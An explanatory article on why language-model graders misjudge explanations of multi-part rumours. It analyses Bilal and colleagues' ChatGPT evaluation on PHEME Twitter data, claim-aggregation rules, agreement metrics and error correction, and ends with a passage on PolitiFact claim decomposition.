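# Why language-model evaluators misjudge claims with several checkable parts, and what this means for automated rumour verification

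## Rumours, evaluators and claims with several parts

A rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed or refuted it. Rumour verification, a part of automated fact-checking, is the task of deciding whether such a claim is true, false or still unverified. Some systems use large language models to check the claims, and others use them to grade the explanations that come with a verdict. When grading, a model often accepts an explanation as settling a claim when it settles only part of the claim or none of it. Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, reported this pattern in ChatGPT's grading of explanations of Twitter rumours and linked it to rumours that contain several facts worth checking.

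### Rumours and the label "unverified"

In their survey *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017) define a rumour as an item that is unverified when it is posted. They reject the use of the word to mean a falsehood, which is common in everyday speech and appears in some computing papers. A rumour may turn out to be true, partly false or entirely false, or it may stay unresolved. A verification system therefore receives the posts about a rumour, sometimes with outside sources such as news articles, and labels the rumour true, false or unverified.

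The evidence is thin mainly because facts about a breaking story come out piecemeal. In the first hours there may be no article to check a rumour against, only replies from other users. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016), journalists on the research team tracked nine news stories on Twitter and marked the tweet that resolved each rumour, where they could find one. The median true rumour took about 2 hours to resolve and the median false one more than 14. Of the 330 conversation threads studied closely, 159 concerned rumours that proved true, 68 concerned false ones, and 103 concerned rumours that remained unverified. The replies were a poor substitute for evidence, because users tended to support any rumour that was still unresolved.

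So nearly a third of those threads had no true-or-false answer to find, and many of the others had none for the first few hours. A system that must always choose between true and false would have to guess in these cases. "Unverified" is a judgement about the evidence available at the time, so even a correct one can be out of date within hours. Giving this answer instead of true or false is called abstention.

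Fact-checkers differ on whether to allow a verdict of "unproven". Snopes uses it for claims that the evidence can neither establish nor definitively refute, according to Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes*. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", and no such category. It puts the burden of proof on the speaker, according to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*. A verifier trained only on PolitiFact's labels would have no examples of abstention to learn from. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had human annotators treat every part of a claim as unverified by default, and leave it that way if they found no evidence or the evidence conflicted.

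### Checking a claim and grading an explanation

A verifier takes a claim and some evidence and returns a veracity label. An evaluator, also called a judge, grades the verifier's output. The same language model can do either job, but the mistakes differ. A verifier fails when it labels a false rumour true, while an evaluator fails when it passes an explanation from which no reader could reach a verdict. Passing such an explanation is a mistake even if the verifier's label is right.

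Bilal and colleagues grade explanations on two properties. An explanation is informative if a reader can work out a veracity label from it, and faithful if that label matches the verifier's. Suppose a verifier has labelled the claim "The central station is closed" as false. "Reporters at the station describe trains running normally" is informative and faithful. "The operator has announced the closure" is informative but unfaithful, because it suggests the claim is true. "Passengers are furious with the operator" is uninformative. If the verifier's label is wrong, an explanation with both properties leads the reader to the same wrong label.

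Developers use models as graders mainly because people are slow and expensive, which is the reason *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) gives. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that a model judge allows continuous monitoring and quick iteration. The case for model judges is stronger for free-text explanations, which often have no reference answer for comparison. In some uses, human grading is not feasible. For example, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, trained a model to break claims into questions, and a judge model had to score each question several times in every training attempt.

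The same project shows why the grades need checking. When Roy Dipta and colleagues asked the judge how relevant each question was to its claim, it scored almost every question at about 0.9, even those only loosely connected to the claim. They replaced this request with a test that removes the answer to one question and checks whether the judge's verdict on the claim changes. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, many other pipelines treat a judge's output as ground truth or correct it only roughly.

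### Three ways to combine the parts

A complex claim contains more than one fact worth checking. For example, the invented rumour "A fire has closed the central station and two people have died" has two sub-claims, that a fire has closed the station and that two people have died in the fire. Someone could confirm either one without knowing anything about the other. An article that reports the closure but does not mention casualties partially supports the rumour.

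A phrase counts as a sub-claim only if it is check-worthy, meaning factual, verifiable and important enough to be worth the effort, so "a terrible fire" would not count. Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *ContextClaim*, point out that views of what is important vary between institutions and regions and shift over time, whereas verifiability depends on whether outside evidence could in principle settle the matter. Cruder tests can find complex claims in bulk. For example, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, used a verb count to find complex PolitiFact claims, which they then split into yes-or-no questions.

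Splitting a claim in this way is called decomposition. It produces a verdict on each part, so a system also needs an aggregation rule to combine these into one verdict on the whole claim.

Under the strict rule, the whole claim is true if every sub-claim is true, false if any sub-claim is false, and unverified otherwise. If false counts as 0, unverified as ½ and true as 1, the whole takes the lowest value among its parts. Several systems use a version of this rule. *VeriTrail* (2025) requires support for all parts of a claim before it returns "fully supported". *TRUST Agents* (2026) requires every part of a conjunction to hold and can treat the whole as uncertain when one part is uncertain. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) applies a related check without giving each part its own verdict. If the judge returns "supported" but does not also report that the evidence covers the claim's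 assertions, a program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

A second rule rates a claim by the share of its sub-claims that are true. Chen and colleagues computed the fraction of questions answered "yes" and divided the range from 0 to 1 into six equal bands, one for each PolitiFact rating. A claim with a fraction of one half is rated "half true".

Under the third rule, the whole claim gets the verdict on its central sub-claim, and the rest counts as detail. Snopes's ratings are close to this rule. In the definitions that Propaganda Critic reproduces, "mostly true" means that a claim's primary elements are demonstrably true but some ancillary details may be inaccurate.

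If the closure counts as the central part of the station rumour, the rules give these results:

| State of the evidence | Strict rule | Share of true sub-claims | Central sub-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure true, deaths unverified | Unverified | ½ | True |
| Closure true, deaths false | False | ½ | True |
| Closure unverified, deaths false | False | 0 | Unverified |
| Both true | True | 1 | True |

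The three rules return three different answers for the second row, even though everyone agrees about both facts. The share rule also gives the first two rows the same score, so it cannot distinguish a refuted part from one that nobody has been able to check. The central rule is weak because someone has to choose which part is central, and a passenger's family would probably not choose the closure.

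The strict rule can look pedantic. Akhter and colleagues discuss a tweet from March 2015 reporting that a Germanwings jet with 148 people on board had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Three of its four sub-claims were true, but the plane carried 150 people. The tweet is false under the strict rule and scores ¾ under the share rule, which is "mostly true" on PolitiFact's scale. Its label in the dataset is "true", and the researchers defend this by arguing that the crash mattered more than an early error in the count.

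*ToE* (2026) uses an intermediate rule that gives each sub-claim an importance weight, with the weights adding up to one. In a simple weighted average, equal weights match the share rule, and putting all the weight on one part matches the central rule. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) departs further from the strict rule. Its instructions reserve "refutes" for claims whose every material part is refuted and use "conflicting" where support and refutation coexist.

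In any test of an evaluator, a model and a human assessor may read the evidence the same way but reach different verdicts because they combine the parts differently. Their disagreement will then look like a misreading. The strict rule seems the best reference point for judging whether an explanation settles a whole claim, because it is the only one of the three main rules under which a single unaddressed part always prevents the verdict "true".

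### Why more parts bring more errors

Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of judging each sub-claim correctly, regardless of whether it judges the others correctly. It will judge both parts of a two-part claim correctly 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), all three parts of a three-part claim about 73% of the time, and all five parts of a five-part claim about 59% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator that must check whether an explanation covers each part of a claim.

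The effect of these errors on the final verdict depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose a claim has three parts, the strict rule applies, and the verifier answers only true or false, with 90% accuracy on each part. If all three parts are true, a single error changes the verdict to false, so the verdict is right 73% of the time. If exactly one part is false, the verdict is wrong only when the verifier misjudges that part and gets the other two right, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8% of the time. The verdict is then right in 92% of cases, including 19% in which the verifier misjudges at least one part. The verifier therefore misjudges true complex claims more often than false ones, and its accuracy on a test set will depend partly on the mix of the two.

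Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the parts of a claim share a context. A verifier that confuses the station with one of the same name in another city may get both the closure and the deaths wrong. The parts often share evidence too. In a standard set-up that Akhter and colleagues tested, the model receives the same articles for every sub-claim, so one misleading article could cause several wrong verdicts.

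Dependence between errors can raise or lower the chance of judging a whole claim correctly. If an evaluator is 90% accurate on each of three parts, its chance of getting all three right ranges from 70%, if no two errors ever fall on the same claim, to 90%, if the errors always occur together. With independent errors the chance is about 73%, near the bottom of that range. But errors that occur together are harder to catch, because the verdicts on the other parts can't be used to detect them.

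Asking a second model may not help much either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges graded the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning. They agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (0.41 versus 0.09, corrected for chance), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The judges may therefore share errors, but this evidence is weak because the annotators agreed so little that their average is a noisy standard.

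### Measuring agreement and accuracy

An invented example shows how most of the usual measures work. Human assessors read 100 explanations and find 80 informative and 20 uninformative. An evaluator accepts 76 of the 80 as informative, along with 12 of the 20. The 12 uninformative explanations it accepts are false positives, and the 4 informative ones it rejects are false negatives.

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, here 76 + 8 = 84%. That is only four percentage points more than a grader would score by accepting every item without reading it.

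Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the maximum possible gain over chance. The humans accept 80% of the explanations and the evaluator 88%, so chance would produce agreement of 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.728. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or 0.41. Researchers usually call values between 0.2 and 0.4 fair, as *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) notes.

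Kappa can mislead in the other direction when almost every item gets the same answer. If two assessors each accept 95 explanations out of 100 and disagree about ten, they agree 90% of the time. They would be expected to agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. It is safer to report both percentage agreement and kappa.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. Suppose three raters judge whether each of ten explanations is informative, and they agree unanimously on seven and split two to one on three. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, so average agreement is (7 + 3 × ⅓) / 10 = 0.80. If 21 of the 30 individual ratings are "informative", chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

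Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 compare a system's labels with the correct ones and give rare labels as much weight as common ones. Balanced accuracy is calculated by finding the share of items the system gets right for each correct label, then averaging those shares. The evaluator above gets 95% of the informative explanations and 40% of the uninformative ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 67.5%.

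F1 for a given label is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct, and recall, the share of items that should get the label and do. It is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. The evaluator's F1 is 0.90 for "informative" and 0.50 for "uninformative", so its macro-F1 is 0.70.

| Measure | Evaluator in the example | Grader that accepts everything |
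|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

Rumour data have the same imbalance. On the 330 Twitter threads above, a verifier that always answered "true" would be right 48% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 33% and a macro-F1 of 0.22.

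## ChatGPT grading explanations of Twitter rumours

Bilal and colleagues wanted to explain a rumour verifier's labels in ordinary sentences, not to test language models as graders. Nobody had written reference explanations for their rumours, so they had ChatGPT grade the explanations they generated, then compared a sample of its grades with the judgements of two human annotators. ChatGPT's errors on complex claims showed up in that comparison.

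The graders in the study are all 2023 models: a fixed version of ChatGPT from March, a second version from June, and GPT-4. Their error rates are a poor guide to models released since. The wording of the grading task and the effect of the errors on the study's results are of more lasting interest.

### The rumours and their explanations

The rumours come from PHEME, the Twitter collection from which Zubiaga and colleagues drew the 330 threads they studied closely. The team began recording tweets as soon as its journalists spotted a news event likely to produce rumours, and kept those with enough retweets (as many as 100 were required for the largest events). The journalists picked out the rumours, grouped tweets that told the same story, and labelled each story true, false or unverified. Bilal and colleagues used the collection's five breaking-news events: the Sydney café siege, the Ottawa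 and Charlie Hebdo shootings, the Germanwings crash and the unrest in Ferguson. These include 2,107 rumour threads, each a tweet and its replies, but the threads cover only 234 stories.

Every tweet in a PHEME story shares the story's label, so a tweet that reports several things has no separate label for each. For example, in a smaller event outside these five, the journalists filed a tweet that mentioned a stroke and an illness under the story "Putin is facing a palace coup". Bilal and colleagues write that explanations covering every part of a tweet would require annotators to label the collection again. Akhter and colleagues later had people label Twitter rumours part by part.

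The verifier is a graph neural network, which treats a thread as a network of posts linked by replies. It also receives an estimate of each post's stance towards the rumour. The researchers tested it on each of five events after training it on the other four. Its overall macro-F1 was 0.434, which matches the best earlier system they cite but means it was often wrong.

To explain a label, the researchers work out which posts produced it. The verifier represents each post as a list of numbers, and an attribution method gives each number a weight for how far it pushed the verifier towards its label. A post's importance is the sum of its weights. The researchers discard posts with a negative total, since these count against the label. They then feed the remaining posts, or only the top half or top quarter, to a summariser that states the main story in a group of tweets and then the majority opinion.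 The top quarter carries 75% of the thread's total importance and the top half 93%.

A summary that follows this template usually opens by repeating all or part of the rumour, then reports what users think. A grader could easily mistake the opening sentence for confirmation of the rumour, although it is not evidence.

For comparison, the researchers also tried the single most important reply, the single reply closest in meaning to the rumour, and a summary of the whole thread by a model trained on news articles. They used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, which gave similar results. On a thread of 15 posts, integrated gradients took half a second and Shapley values took more than half an hour.

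### An informative explanation can be incomplete

The grading standard comes from *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, in which Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained models to explain PolitiFact's verdicts by picking sentences from its long articles. To test whether an explanation was informative, they showed it to two annotators along with the claim and asked each to give a verdict or say that the information was insufficient. Both annotators found the information insufficient for 25% of the explanations from a model that had learned only to imitate PolitiFact's own summaries, compared with 6.5% of the summaries themselves. Even for the summaries, the annotators disagreed with each other 47% of the time.

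Atanasova and colleagues treated completeness as a separate criterion, which they called coverage, meaning that an explanation should include every point that matters to the fact-check. In one of their examples, a political opponent claimed that Gwen Moore, a member of Congress from Wisconsin, had missed nearly 17% of House votes in one quarter and was the state's most absent member. One automatic explanation compares the 17% with typical absence rates, then ends with the unanswered question of whether Moore was the most absent. A reader might still guess "true" from it, so the explanation could pass as informative while leaving half of the claim unresolved.

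Bilal and colleagues used informativeness as their criterion and left out coverage. They had to adapt informativeness because a rumour can be unverified. In the PolitiFact test, "insufficient information" meant that the explanation had failed, whereas in the rumour test an explanation succeeds if it shows that a claim is unverified. Graders must therefore make a fine distinction between an explanation that shows there is too little evidence to settle the claim and one that merely provides too little evidence itself.

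The prompt gives ChatGPT a claim and an explanation and offers four answers. A, B and C mean that the explanation confirms the claim to be true, false or unverified, and D means that the explanation is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. Users' opinions count as well as evidence, so an explanation qualifies for A if it shows users believing the claim, for B if it shows them denying it, and for C if it shows them doubting it. D applies only if the explanation mentions no evidence and the users it describes do not address whether the claim is true.

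None of the four answers fits an explanation that addresses only one part of a claim. Read literally, D does not apply because the explanation mentions some evidence, so the grader has to pick a label for the whole claim.

The prompt also contains ten worked examples, none of which shows partial coverage. Two have claims with several parts. In one, a tweet reports snipers on the National Art Gallery while people remain barricaded inside Parliament, and users doubt the whole report, so the answer is C. In the other, a tweet gives the name and nationality of the Germanwings co-pilot. The explanation states only that he had no political or religious background, so the answer is D.

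Some newer prompts close this gap. Roy Dipta and colleagues tell their judge to list the sub-claims, give a verdict on each and combine the verdicts by the strict rule, so a claim can't be rated "supported" if any part has no matching evidence. The coverage check in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* serves the same purpose.

### One claim, six explanations

Bilal and colleagues report ChatGPT's grades for six explanations of a tweet from the Ottawa shooting of October 2014. The tweet claims that a Canadian soldier has died, a parliamentary guard is wounded, and Parliament Hill is still in lockdown. The verifier labelled the tweet unverified. Their table marks which of the three sub-claims each explanation touches on.

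| Explanation | Soldier dead | Guard wounded | Parliament locked down | ChatGPT's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important reply | Absent | Absent | Absent | Uninformative |
| Most similar reply | Repeated | Repeated | Repeated | True |
| Summary of top quarter of posts | Repeated | Absent | Repeated, then disputed | False |
| Summary of top half | Repeated, then doubted | Absent | Absent | Unverified |
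| Summary of all important posts | Repeated, then doubted in jest | Absent | Repeated | Unverified |
| News-style summary of whole thread | Repeated, then doubted | Repeated | Absent | Unverified |

The most important of the six replies is an abusive call for revenge on Muslims. ChatGPT rightly rejected it and passed the other five. Only the reply that copies the tweet covers all three parts of the claim, and none of the explanations adds anything specific about the guard.

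It is odd that ChatGPT passed the copied tweet, because one of the prompt's examples has an explanation that repeats a claim about three deaths and adds that users are praying, and the correct answer for that example is D. ChatGPT may have read the reposted text as a user believing the claim, which the wording of answer A allows.

Under the strict rule, an explanation that skips one part of a claim can settle the label only if it refutes another part. Doubt about a part rules out "true" but leaves "false" possible, because another part might still be refuted. So of the four summaries, only the one graded "false" could settle the label without addressing the part about the guard, and only if users' complaints about the lockdown reports count as refutation, which they do under the prompt. But that summary also opens with the statement that Parliament Hill is in lockdown, and later calls the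 lockdown a ploy, which presupposes that the lockdown happened.

The three "unverified" grades match the verifier's label, so ChatGPT scored those summaries as faithful. The annotators' grades for the six explanations are not public, so readers cannot tell which of ChatGPT's five passes the annotators disagreed with.

One of the five was also unstable. In a pilot test, the researchers had ChatGPT grade four of these explanations three times at each of six temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Of the 72 grades, 68 matched the table. The other four graded the summary of all important posts "true" instead of "unverified". At temperature zero, the setting used in the study, ChatGPT gave each explanation the same grade every time, which makes the results repeatable but hides that the model was close to giving a different answer.

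### How often the models agreed with people

For the human check, Bilal and colleagues sampled 50 threads, balanced across the five events and the three labels. Two PhD students in computer science each graded 300 explanations, or six per thread, as in the Ottawa example. They used the same instructions and examples as ChatGPT, after meeting the research team to make sure they understood the task.

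The annotators agreed with each other on whether an explanation was informative 82% of the time. The March version of ChatGPT agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, the June version 64% and GPT-4 63%. A grader that marked every explanation as informative would have agreed with them 58% of the time.

The appendix gives the counts behind these percentages, but its tables contain errors. The rows are labelled "Annotator", but they must show the model's grades, and the columns the annotators', because the column totals are the same for the June version and GPT-4 (350 informative and 250 uninformative) and the annotators' totals can't depend on which model is being tested. The counts for the March version add up to 500 instead of 600. Changing one cell from 169 to 269 brings the total to 600 and the column sums to 350 and 250, and it reproduces the published 69%. In GPT-4's table of veracity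 labels, an 84 must be a 4 for a similar reason.

| | ChatGPT, March | ChatGPT, June | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative explanations passed | 269 of 350 (77%) | 236 of 350 (67%) | 160 of 350 (46%) |
| Uninformative explanations passed | 107 of 250 (43%) | 104 of 250 (42%) | 30 of 250 (12%) |
| Agreement with annotators | 69% | 64% | 63% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 63% | 67% |

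The March version passed 43% of the explanations that annotators considered uninformative. GPT-4 passed only 12% of them, but it also rejected 190 of the 350 informative ones (54%). The two models had about the same balanced accuracy, so GPT-4 was much stricter but not obviously better at telling informative explanations from uninformative ones. Bilal and colleagues sensibly conclude that the choice should depend on which error matters more and on cost, since GPT-4 was then 20 times as expensive.

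They also describe both versions of ChatGPT as biased towards passing explanations. This is less clear for the June version, because it wrongly rejected 114 explanations and wrongly passed 104.

These are counts of judgements, two for each explanation. The annotators disagreed on about 54 of the 300 explanations, so any answer from ChatGPT on those had to contradict one of them. They agreed that about 98 were uninformative, and ChatGPT passed between 27 and 53 of those (28% to 54%). ChatGPT therefore made many errors on clear cases, but 43% is only a rough estimate of how often.

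Bilal and colleagues are more positive about the result than these figures warrant. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.441 for ChatGPT and describe the agreement between models and humans as good. The repaired counts give 0.441 only with the two annotators and ChatGPT as three raters, so the figure includes the annotators' agreement with each other. Kappa is about 0.35 between ChatGPT and the annotators, and about 0.63 between the two annotators.

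Their benchmark is also lenient. They point out that 0.441 is higher than the 0.27 to 0.40 that Atanasova and colleagues found, but those values measure how closely two people agreed on a verdict for a PolitiFact claim, which is a different task on different material.

Nobody appears to have rerun this test with newer models, although researchers still use models to grade explanations. *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) used GPT-4 to rate the informativeness of explanations on a five-point scale, including explanations of half-true claims. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) used a panel of four newer models (DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3) as judges for a benchmark of claims that take several steps to verify, and its scores include informativeness.

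### Wrong labels on informative explanations

The second part of the human check tested how often annotators and models took the same verdict from an explanation they both considered informative. The two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The March version of ChatGPT agreed with the annotators 68% of the time, the June version 74% and GPT-4 80%.

The models may not have improved as steadily as this suggests, because each was scored on a different set of explanations. The comparison leaves out any explanation that the model had rejected, so GPT-4 was scored on 160 judgements and the March version on 269. If GPT-4 passed mainly the clearest explanations, its labels would have been easier to get right. Bilal and colleagues suggest that more recent models may be more reliable evaluators, but the order reverses when all 350 judgements of "informative" are counted. The March version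 passed the explanation and gave the annotator's label in 184 cases (53%), the June version in 175 (50%) and GPT-4 in 128 (37%).

ChatGPT's most common mistake was to answer "unverified" where the annotator had answered "true". Bilal and colleagues report that this accounted for 58 of 75 errors (77%), but their table shows 85 errors in total, which makes the share 68%.

The researchers suspect that ChatGPT makes these mistakes because it misses subtle cues. They do not attribute them to complex claims. In an example from the Sydney siege, the claim is "A sixth hostage has escaped from the Lindt cafe in Sydney!" The explanation is a reply whose author thinks Channel 7 is reporting that the hostage-taker is getting agitated because of it. The author also thinks it is time to go in. The annotator chose "true" because the reply takes the escape for granted, but ChatGPT chose "unverified".

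The cue is real, but the example is less clear-cut than Bilal and colleagues suggest. The reply is second-hand and hedged, and it doesn't confirm that this was the sixth hostage to escape. A reader who treats the number as a separate fact could defend "unverified". The annotator seems to have judged the claim by its central part, the escape. Some of the 58 errors may therefore be disagreements about how to combine the parts of a claim, though we can't tell how many from one example.

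ChatGPT too often judged explanations to be informative, but too rarely judged that they showed a claim to be true. If the model simply gave partial support too much weight, we would expect too many "true" labels, but it wrongly answered "true" only 7 times in 269.

The mislabelling also affects the faithfulness scores. Across all threads, ChatGPT graded about 30% of the best summaries as faithful to the verifier and 46% as unfaithful. Some of the "unfaithful" summaries probably pointed to the verifier's label and ChatGPT misread them.

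### The case for blaming complex claims

Bilal and colleagues report, in a single sentence, that false positives occur when the rumour is a complex claim. They do not say how many of the 107 false positives involved complex claims, or how often ChatGPT wrongly passed explanations of simple ones. Without the rate for simple claims, even a large number of false positives on complex claims would be hard to interpret.

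A rough calculation suggests that claim complexity does not explain all of ChatGPT's false positives. The verb-count test of Chen and colleagues classifies 22% of PHEME's claims as complex. At that rate, about 11 of the 50 sampled threads would have been complex, accounting for 132 of the 600 judgements. If annotators found explanations of complex claims uninformative as often as the rest, they would have rejected about 55 of the 132. Even if ChatGPT had passed all 55, about half of its false positives would still have come from simple claims.

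There are three possible answers to this. Explanations of complex claims may be uninformative more often than others because they leave parts out. The sample may have contained more complex claims than average. A verb count can also miss a complex claim like the one about the co-pilot, which gives a name and a nationality in one short clause. Settling the matter would require breaking down the 300 explanations by complexity, and the annotations needed to do so already exist.

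If complex claims do cause more false positives, a plausible reason is that the prompt doesn't say how to treat partial coverage. This is a conjecture, because Bilal and colleagues did not test a different prompt on this question. It also counts against this explanation that the annotators worked from the same instructions and examples, yet rejected explanations that ChatGPT passed. At most, the prompt left the treatment of partial coverage open to interpretation, and the annotators and ChatGPT interpreted it differently. The annotators' meeting with the research team may have helped them decide how to treat it.

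Repetition is another possible cause, and it would affect simple claims too. The summaries tend to open by restating the rumour, and Bilal and colleagues warn that the reply most similar to a rumour tends to repeat it. An evaluator that mistakes repetition for confirmation would pass many uninformative explanations, however many sub-claims the rumour contains. Complex claims could make this worse, since a summary that repeats two parts out of three looks like a substantial answer. The published figures do not separate these causes.

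### What the errors do to the results

Bilal and colleagues used ChatGPT's grades to compare kinds of explanation across all 1,233 threads with at least ten posts and enough text. In their main result, ChatGPT graded 77% of the summaries of important posts as informative, against an average of 49% for the other kinds. An evaluator that passes 43% of uninformative explanations and rejects 23% of informative ones will distort such figures, but there is a standard correction.

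Suppose that a share θ of explanations are truly informative. The evaluator passes a proportion q₁ of those (its sensitivity) and rejects a proportion q₀ of the uninformative ones (its specificity). The share it passes overall is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct the apparent frequency of a disease for errors in the diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges. The human check gives q₁ = 269/350 = 0.769 and q₀ = 143/250 = 0.572 for the March version of ChatGPT, so the denominator is 0.341. The table applies the formula to six kinds of explanation, using integrated gradients for those that need an attribution method.

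| Explanation | Passed by ChatGPT | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Most important reply | 33% | −29% |
| Most similar reply | 69% | 77% |
| News-style summary of whole thread | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of top quarter of posts | 76% | 98% |
| Summary of top half | 78% as printed, probably 77% | 103% as printed, probably 100% |
| Summary of all important posts | 75% | 95% |

A share can't be negative or exceed 100%. The impossible values arise because ChatGPT passed only 33% of the most important replies. If it passes 43% of uninformative explanations and 77% of informative ones, it must pass between 43% and 77% of any mix of the two.

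The 103% deserves less weight than the −29%. The published percentages for the top-half summaries add up to 99, and the printed uninformative share, 22.11% of 1,233 threads, does not give a whole number of threads. Replacing it with 23.11% fixes both problems and brings the corrected informative share to 100%. It is possible that every one of these summaries was informative, but the Ottawa examples make that hard to believe. Sampling error could account for a small overshoot here. It is a less plausible explanation for the replies, because even if no reply was informative, the true pass rate for uninformative explanations would have to be about ten points lower than the estimate.

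The more likely explanation is that ChatGPT's error rates differ between kinds of explanation. The rate on single replies is probably well below 43%, because an angry reply with no bearing on the rumour is easy to reject. The rate on summaries is probably higher, because a fluent summary that repeats part of the rumour is harder to reject. The pooled rates average over these differences, so they give a reasonable estimate for the six kinds together (66% informative, compared with 58% in the annotators' sample) but nonsensical ones for some individual kinds.

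*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyses this problem for comparisons between models. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The formula multiplies any mismatch in the error rates by 1/J, which is about 3 for ChatGPT here. Fiedler had two judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. In the worst case, a correction using the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

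The ranking of explanations could be wrong in the same way. Suppose, to take invented figures, that ChatGPT passes 90% of informative summaries and 60% of uninformative ones, but only 50% of informative single replies and 10% of uninformative ones. Then pass rates of 77% for summaries and 33% for replies would both mean that about 57% were informative, and the summaries would have no advantage.

Bilal and colleagues ran a separate classifier over the most important replies that ChatGPT had rejected, and it marked 64% of them as comments with no bearing on whether the rumour was true. Most of those rejections were therefore probably right, and summaries probably are more informative than single replies. But if ChatGPT is more lenient towards summaries, the gap of 44 percentage points between the best summaries and the most important replies overstates their advantage.

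Fiedler's remedy is to estimate a judge's error rates separately for each thing being compared. The human check may already contain the data for this, since 50 threads with six explanations each would give 50 explanations of each kind. But if four in ten were uninformative, ChatGPT's false-positive rate for each kind would be based on only about 20 explanations, with a margin of error of roughly ±20 percentage points.

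## PolitiFact claims split into yes-or-no questions

Bilal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues to explain why complex claims are hard to judge. The study turned PolitiFact's fact-checks into lists of yes-or-no questions that professional fact-checkers had to answer before rating a claim. About 30% of the questions concerned something the claim does not state. The study did not test language models as graders.

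### Rebuilding a fact-check

Each PolitiFact article contains a paragraph, the justification, that gives the main reasons for the rating. The researchers hired eight freelance annotators with experience in literature or politics, showed them each claim with its justification, and asked them to infer the questions the fact-checker had answered and supply the answers. If the justification skipped part of the claim, the annotators added a question about that part. With two annotators assigned to each of 1,200 claims, the group wrote 6,555 questions, or about 2.7 per annotator per claim. The researchers named the dataset ClaimDecomp.

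On a sample of 50 claims, 18% of one annotator's questions had no counterpart in the other's set, which Chen and colleagues reasonably treat as high agreement. But both annotators had read the same justification, so the result shows that people extract similar questions from an explanation, not that they would think of the same questions from the claim alone.

### Counting verbs to find complex claims

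The researchers began with 6,859 claims and removed those that had three or fewer verbs or lacked a justification, which left 1,494 (22%). They reasoned that a short claim, such as one about how many Canadians live undocumented in the United States, usually depends on a single statistic.

The test is easy to run, but it classifies some complex claims as simple and some simple claims as complex. One of the researchers' main examples is a January 2021 Facebook post claiming that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, bought $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. A fact-checker would have to check the purchase, its timing and the content of the order, but the test classifies the post as simple because it has only three verbs ("bought", "signed" and "be").

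The post still appears among the annotated examples. The researchers may have counted "stated" in the line that introduces each claim with its speaker and date, which would bring the total to four. If so, the published threshold is stricter when applied to tweets, which have no such line, than it was in the original test.

The opposite mistake occurs with a claim by Texas congressman Chip Roy, who said in May 2020 that Wisconsin had seen no statistically significant spike in coronavirus cases related to its recent vote. His rambling wording contains at least four verbs ("has", "had", "was" and another "had"), so it passes as complex, although it makes only one assertion.

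Some claims are hard to check for reasons that have little to do with how many parts they have. *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) describes claims that rest on a presupposition, and others for which no single source covers the whole subject. Counting verbs is therefore a reasonable way to collect mostly complex claims, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular claim is complex. In a study of evaluators, randomly misclassifying claims as simple or complex would also make the error rates for the two groups look more alike than they are.

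### Questions that are not in the claim

An annotator wrote three questions about the Tesla post: whether Pelosi bought the stock when the post says she did, whether the order covers all federal vehicles, and whether the purchases were improper insider trading. The first two are literal, meaning that someone could write them from the claim alone. The third is implied, because someone would ask it only after seeing what the post insinuates. The justification answers only the third, with a "no", and the annotator marked the other two "unknown".

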